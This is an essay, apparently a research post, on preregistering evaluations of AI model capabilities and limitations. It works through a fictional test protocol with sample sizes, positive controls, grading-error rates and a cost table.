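In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes testing people on how well they predict what a model will do. A regulator would describe a new set of tests to a developer, prevent the developer from running them, and ask which ones the model will pass. Chan suggests comparing the answers with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. The same method could be used to test claims about limitations, because someone who understands why models fail at a task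 should be better at predicting which problems they will fail than people who know only their average score.

### Templates and official guidance

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom a researcher has without a registered plan. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked combinations to support almost any conclusion. Even agreement between three models is weak evidence if the researcher tested six and reported only the three that agreed.

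Under Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the token budget and the rules for retries and refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. If they plan to test several models, they must name them all and report every result. The plan can branch if the researchers set the rule for branching in advance. For example, they may commit to switching to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

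Dishonest researchers can leave out their pilot runs. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a partial remedy. In its six-phase protocol, researchers file a time-stamped registration of their plan at the end of the third phase and report every departure from it at the end of the last. Reviewers can comment on the plan before the test begins. If they require even a small change, someone who has secretly finished the study has to run it again. Researchers can also register privately, but this offers less protection if no independent person reviews the plan.

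Official guidance is moving in the same direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary to adopt. According to the Manifund proposal, the draft compares setting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

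Hardly anyone follows this advice yet. The Manifund proposal reports that *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project to standardise reports on AI tests, looked for preregistration information on 635 benchmarks and found none. The proposal also reviews 29 case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks. A reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of them.

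### The debate in language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were debating preregistration before most of these proposals existed. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) made the case for it in *Preregistering NLP research*, where they drafted questions for different kinds of study and argued for registered reports. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) then presented both sides in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, written as a dialogue between two invented philosophers.

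The critic in the dialogue argues that much good research begins without a hypothesis. For example, a 2019 study of a multilingual version of BERT found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, especially similar ones, and the researchers could hardly have predicted everything that turned out to matter. The defender replies that such exploratory work need not be registered. The critic responds that if registration becomes a mark of prestige, supervisors will steer students away from exploration. Vaccaro answers that a surprising result gains credibility when researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study. Limitation claims fit this pattern well, because people often notice a failure by accident and can then register a test of it.

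The critic also notes that researchers can look at the data before they register. The defender suggests registering before collecting any data, but this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce a new dataset. Waiting for the next model solves this problem when the model is a measuring tool, because each new model produces new data from the same texts. It doesn't solve it for tests of ability, because the new model may have trained on the old problems. A model's release date can also serve as a deadline for registration. Søgaard and colleagues note that NLP has no clear deadline like the first patient's enrolment in a drug trial.

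The objection about paperwork is harder to dismiss. The critic expects short preregistration forms to grow until they hide more than they reveal. Vaccaro accepts that detailed plans take work and may commit researchers to an analysis they later regret, but considers this better than not knowing how many analyses they tried. The burden need not be large, since Thomas and colleagues fit their template into the eight fields of an ordinary AsPredicted form.

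Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of preregistering an experiment that takes $1 and 30 seconds to repeat. Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easier to search for a wanted result. Repeating the published experiment won't expose such a search, because the chosen prompt will often produce the same result again. A sceptic would need to test new problems or other prompts.

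The last objection is that a registered plan may name a model that the provider has since changed. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had to abandon a preregistered study over a similar problem. They wanted a model to judge unfinished arithmetic solutions, and first checked whether its judgements were stable. When they sent identical requests the next day, the agreement between the two sets of rankings was 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement, which was below the 0.99 their plan required.

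A silent update was probably not the main cause. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed about as well as repeats on different days (0.805 and 0.800). Providers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task exaggerated the effect, because the solutions they asked the model to rank were almost tied. They also blame their own plan, since a pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have shown that the model could not meet their thresholds.

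Researchers should therefore measure this noise in a pilot before they register a threshold. They should alternate requests between the old and new models over the same hours, then repeat some of them on another day. If the old model's score has changed by then, a similar change in the new model's score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

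## A complete test protocol, worked through with numbers

This test is fictional, but someone could run it. A supporter claims that no public model released by 31 March 2027 can solve more than 5% of problems of type T without outside tools. A sceptic disagrees. They register a plan on 4 January 2027 and hire an independent organiser to run the test in April.

### Pinning down the claim

Suppose each type T problem describes a flat mechanism of three to six rigid bars joined by hinges. Each hinge turns only through a stated range of angles, and the solver has to explain why the free end can't reach a certain point. "Without outside tools" means the model can't search the web, run code or use a calculator.

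The registered claim mentions only type T, although the supporter might prefer to claim that models lack spatial reasoning, because people would still argue about what "spatial reasoning" means after the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

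The 5% also needs a definition. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The claim is about accuracy on all similar questions, so the test problems have to represent them. The organiser therefore chooses the number of bars and the angle limits at random, and the writers write a problem for each combination. Only 17% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling.

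A model is eligible if anyone can pay to use it by 31 March, which excludes invitation-only previews. The organiser tests four models. One is the strongest available at registration, according to a benchmark named in the plan. The sceptic picks the other three from later releases, so the supporter can't choose weak ones. The result won't apply to any model released after 31 March.

### From 60 problems to 124

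If a model solves none of 60 problems, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. That is just low enough to support the claim, and a single success would make the bound too high.

| Problems solved | Upper bound with 60 problems | Problems needed for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 124 |

A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of solving at least one of 60 problems, so a test of that size that allows no successes would fail to confirm a true claim almost half the time. The plan instead uses 124 problems, called targets. With up to two successes allowed, the same model stays within the limit 87% of the time.

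The plan also needs a threshold for refuting the claim. A model that solves exactly 5% of such problems in the long run would solve 11 or more of the 124 by luck about 4.7% of the time. Testing four models gives four chances for a lucky result, so the plan raises the threshold to 13, which such a model would reach 0.9% of the time. The limit of two successes needs no adjustment, because the claim has to hold for all four models.

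Scores from 3 to 12 are inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 15% would score at least 13 about 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 10% would do so only about half the time. Distinguishing a true rate of 4% from one of 7% requires a much larger test.

The usual formula for error bars fails here because it multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so a score of zero gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They consider the exact method used in the table slightly too cautious, but the choice makes little difference here. With a flat prior, the Bayesian upper bound for zero out of 60 is 4.8%.

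### Repeated attempts are not new problems

Running a model four times on each of 60 problems produces 240 answers. If all 240 are wrong and the tester treats them as independent, the bound appears to fall to 1.2%. But if the model always gets the same result on the same problem, the extra runs add no information about other problems, and the bound is still 4.9%. Similarly, if the 60 failures come from three attempts at each of 20 problems, the bound could be as high as 14%.

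Results on the same problem tend to repeat. After their scored run, Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra try many of the open Erdős problems again, mostly with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, it solved one problem six times out of six and another four times out of four, but it solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. The same pattern appears in less extreme form in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, where two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 problems. Both runs solved four of the same problems, while two sets of six chosen at random would share fewer than one on average.

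The fictional plan therefore counts one final answer per problem. The model can make as many attempts as its budget allows, but it must choose the final answer itself.

### What each result will mean

The test also includes 62 positive controls, each matched to one of the targets. They describe similar mechanisms, but the hinges turn freely and the point is too far away or too close, so adding and subtracting the lengths of the bars explains why the end can't reach it. Some include several points to make the answer as long as a target's. A model passes the controls if it solves at least 50.

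In the table, a model "fails" the targets if it solves at most two and "passes" them if it solves at least 13. The supporter and the sceptic each register a probability for every result.

| Result | Supporter | Sceptic | Permitted conclusion | Registered follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models fail the targets, and at least one also fails the controls | 10% | 10% | None about that model's ability, since the set-up may be at fault | The sceptic repairs the set-up on practice problems, and the organiser tests it on new ones |
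| All models fail the targets but pass the controls | 65% | 20% | The claim holds for these four models in this set-up | The same test on the next eligible model, and a run with ten times the budget |
| The old model and at least one new model pass both | 5% | 25% | The claim is false, and was false when the supporter made it | A search for shortcuts, then new problems that block any it finds |
| The old model fails the targets but passes the controls, and a new model passes both | 10% | 30% | The claim is false, though the old model may have the limitation | The old model tries again with the new model's harness |
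| Anything else, such as a best score of 3 to 12 targets | 10% | 15% | No verdict | A second set of 124 problems, scored separately |

The supporter and the sceptic give the same probability to a faulty set-up, so that result would favour neither. If all the models fail the targets and pass the controls, the result favours the supporter's forecast by log2(0.65 / 0.20), or about 1.7 bits. If only new models pass the targets, the result favours the sceptic's forecast by about 1.6 bits. Even a supporter who is sure of the claim shouldn't put 100% on the result that confirms it, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would solve three or more targets 45% of the time.

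### The sceptic chooses the prompts

The sceptic has the strongest motive to make the models succeed, so the sceptic designs the prompts and any harness. The harness may call the model repeatedly and have it criticise its own drafts, but it must not do the geometry itself. The sceptic gets 40 practice problems with solutions and has until 9 April to work on them, which leaves nine days even for a model released on the last eligible date.

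Each answer has a budget of $10 and a million output tokens. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the same token limit for each of four runs per problem. The plan states both limits because the prices used to calculate spending can be wrong. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so they used those of an older model. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. They corrected the scores afterwards, but the model had planned its work around the wrong balance.

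A large budget doesn't guarantee good elicitation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a web-browsing test in which one harness with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. The sceptic therefore decides how to spend the budget.

### Writing and checking the problems

The writers start after registration. They work offline and don't show the problems to any AI service. They produce 200 targets and 80 controls. The targets are enough for the test and the practice set, with 36 spares.

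For each problem, a second person has to find a valid explanation without seeing the writer's. A program also searches for a combination of angles that would bring the end to the point. If it finds one, the problem is faulty, because the solver would have to explain something false.

Expert review alone misses many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Faulty problems bias a test towards finding a limitation. If 42% of the target problems were unsolvable, a model that solved 8% of the sound ones would appear to solve only 4.6%.

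Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The organiser can do a similar review with an open model on its own computers, which keeps the problems away from the companies whose models it will test.

The search for near-copies needs the same care, because pasting a problem into a search engine reveals it. The organiser searches the web only for general descriptions of the mechanisms and compares the full text of each problem with downloaded copies of public training data.

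Finally, 20 engineering students each attempt a share of the problems with pencil and paper, so that about two people attempt each one. They have 20 minutes per target and no calculator. If the students also solve only 5% of the targets, the models' failure doesn't indicate a weakness peculiar to models. Published human baselines often omit details such as the time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks, mostly for models that interpret images, and found that 49 reported a human baseline but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, also calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

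### Locking and running the test

On 9 April the organiser publishes hashes of the problems, the sceptic's harness, the grading rules and the analysis code. From 12 to 16 April the organiser runs all four models without the supporter or the sceptic present. Some public bodies can also do this work. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers can't see.

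Unlike the June round of First Proof, the plan has a rule for technical failures. If a call returns an error, the organiser retries it up to three times. If it still fails, the organiser replaces that problem with a spare for every model, because counting it as unsolved would help the supporter. A wrong answer or a refusal doesn't count as a technical failure, though the organiser reports refusals separately.

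The organiser then publishes every run, including the practice runs, with the full answers and costs.

### How grading errors create successes

At a threshold of 5%, grading errors matter as much as sample size. Suppose a model solves none of the 124 targets, but the graders wrongly accept 5% of its answers. It will seem to have solved about six, and will stay within the limit of two only 5% of the time, so the test would almost never confirm a true claim.

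An error rate of 5% is normal for experts. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 former olympiad contestants grade more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, then

(1 − *p*)^2 + *p*^2 = 0.904

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. The rate for wrong proofs may be higher, because most disagreements arose when a judge overlooked an error. If all the mistakes were of that kind, and 57% of the double-graded proofs were wrong, as in the whole collection, each judge accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs.

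Automated graders don't solve this problem. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) combined three inexpensive models and compared their verdicts with human grades on 1,000 olympiad proofs. The reported figures imply that a majority vote accepted about 16% of the proofs that human graders had failed, and that requiring all three models to agree reduced this to about 7%. At those rates, a model that solved none of the 124 targets would appear to solve about 20 under the majority rule, easily enough to make a true claim look false. Under the unanimous rule, it would appear to solve about eight. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that a single automated grader tended to score very weak proofs too high.

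A tester can try to correct the score afterwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true rate = (*a* + *r* − 1) / (*r* + *c* − 1)

where *a* is the share of answers the grader accepted, *r* is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and *c* is the share of correct answers it accepts. If the graders accept 8 of 124 answers and both *r* and *c* are 95%, the corrected rate is 1.6%.

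Reducing grading errors is safer than correcting for them afterwards, because nobody knows *r* exactly. If the organiser mixes in 100 answers with known errors and the graders reject 95, the true value of *r* could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. At 98%, the corrected rate is 4.8%, while at 89% the formula gives a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrections become unstable when few answers have known grades.

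In the fictional test, two experts therefore grade each answer independently, and a third decides if they disagree. If each errs 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong final verdict is

3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3 ≈ 0.7%

so a model that solved nothing would have about one false success in 124. The real number may be higher, because a subtle error can fool several experts. The supporter and the sceptic therefore have two weeks to challenge any grade in public. The graders see answers from models and students in the same typeface and without names, along with the 100 planted errors.

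The grading rules also have to be specific. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test with research-level proofs, graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 67% on whether the logic was faulty. The rules for type T list the steps an explanation may skip and require it to cover every combination of hinge angles.

A model can still help the graders. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a model's list of possible errors without a verdict. The judges reported working faster and finding more errors, and their agreement with the model's own verdicts did not increase significantly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise recommends automated grading to supplement human checking, even though its grader's average scores closely matched experts' scores.

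### What it costs

The prices in the table are assumptions. The LessWrong commenter flying buttress reports, based on job postings, that Epoch AI paid $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem. Type T problems should be easier to write than those.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing targets | 200 × $200 | $40,000 |
| Writing controls | 80 × $50 | $4,000 |
| Second solvers | 280 × $40 | $11,200 |
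| Students | 20 × $300 | $6,000 |
| The sceptic's practice runs | Fixed limit | $5,000 |
| Test runs | 4 models × 186 problems × $10 | $7,440 |
| Grading | About 2,528 gradings × $10 | $25,280 |
| Organiser | Fixed fee | $15,000 |
| Total | | $113,920 |

Running the models is only about a tenth of the total cost, and most of the money pays people to write, check and grade. But at the $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed, the test runs alone would cost up to $223,200 and the whole test about $330,000.

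The test needed no human graders because the models had to write their proofs in Lean. This avoids false successes, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, which would be a false failure in a test of a claimed limitation.

### Where the goals conflict

Keeping problems secret protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from finding errors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes openness about procedures, the testers' credentials and validity checks, but not necessarily about problems still in use. The fictional plan follows this proposal until the run and then publishes everything, because a disputed limitation claim is hard to settle if nobody can read the problems.

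After publication, the problems are no longer safe for testing later models. A fixed set would make it easier to compare models over time, but it becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to their list of solutions. They suggest dropping the solved problems when testing models trained after the solutions appeared, and comparing all models on the rest. This prevents contamination, but it removes the problems that proved easiest. GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of the 68 in the scored run, would score zero on the remaining 51. It is better to write a new set and run an old model on it, which costs $1,860 in model calls in the fictional budget, plus grading.

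Web access makes a test more realistic but harder to control. Most people use models with search and code, so a failure without them may have little practical importance. Epoch AI allowed web search on its hardest FrontierMath problems because the problems weren't public and looking up mathematical papers was legitimate. Adamczewski and Bloom cut off the internet but gave the models an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The models could therefore consult the literature, as researchers normally do, without being able to look up recent solutions.

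The fictional claim excludes tools, so the scored run must too. The organiser can add an unscored run with search and code to find out whether the limitation matters in practice. This run should come last, because the models' search queries may leak the test problems.

Speed conflicts with sample size. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and often share a connection that has strict usage limits. Waiting for the release removes those limits, but a newer model may come out before the results are ready. In the fictional test, grading takes about 420 hours of expert time, or roughly a week for 12 graders. With the two weeks for challenges, the final result comes out in mid-May, about six weeks after the last eligible release.

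Repeating runs can use up the money for a larger sample. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that a test of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, would cost about $320,000 with eight runs each.

A stopping rule can save time without weakening the test. If the graders work through the targets in random order, the organiser can announce that the claim is false as soon as the graders confirm a model's 13th success, because later answers can't reduce the count. For a model that solves half the targets, this takes about 26 problems. Confirming the claim takes all 124, since a model with no successes after 60 could still solve three of the rest.
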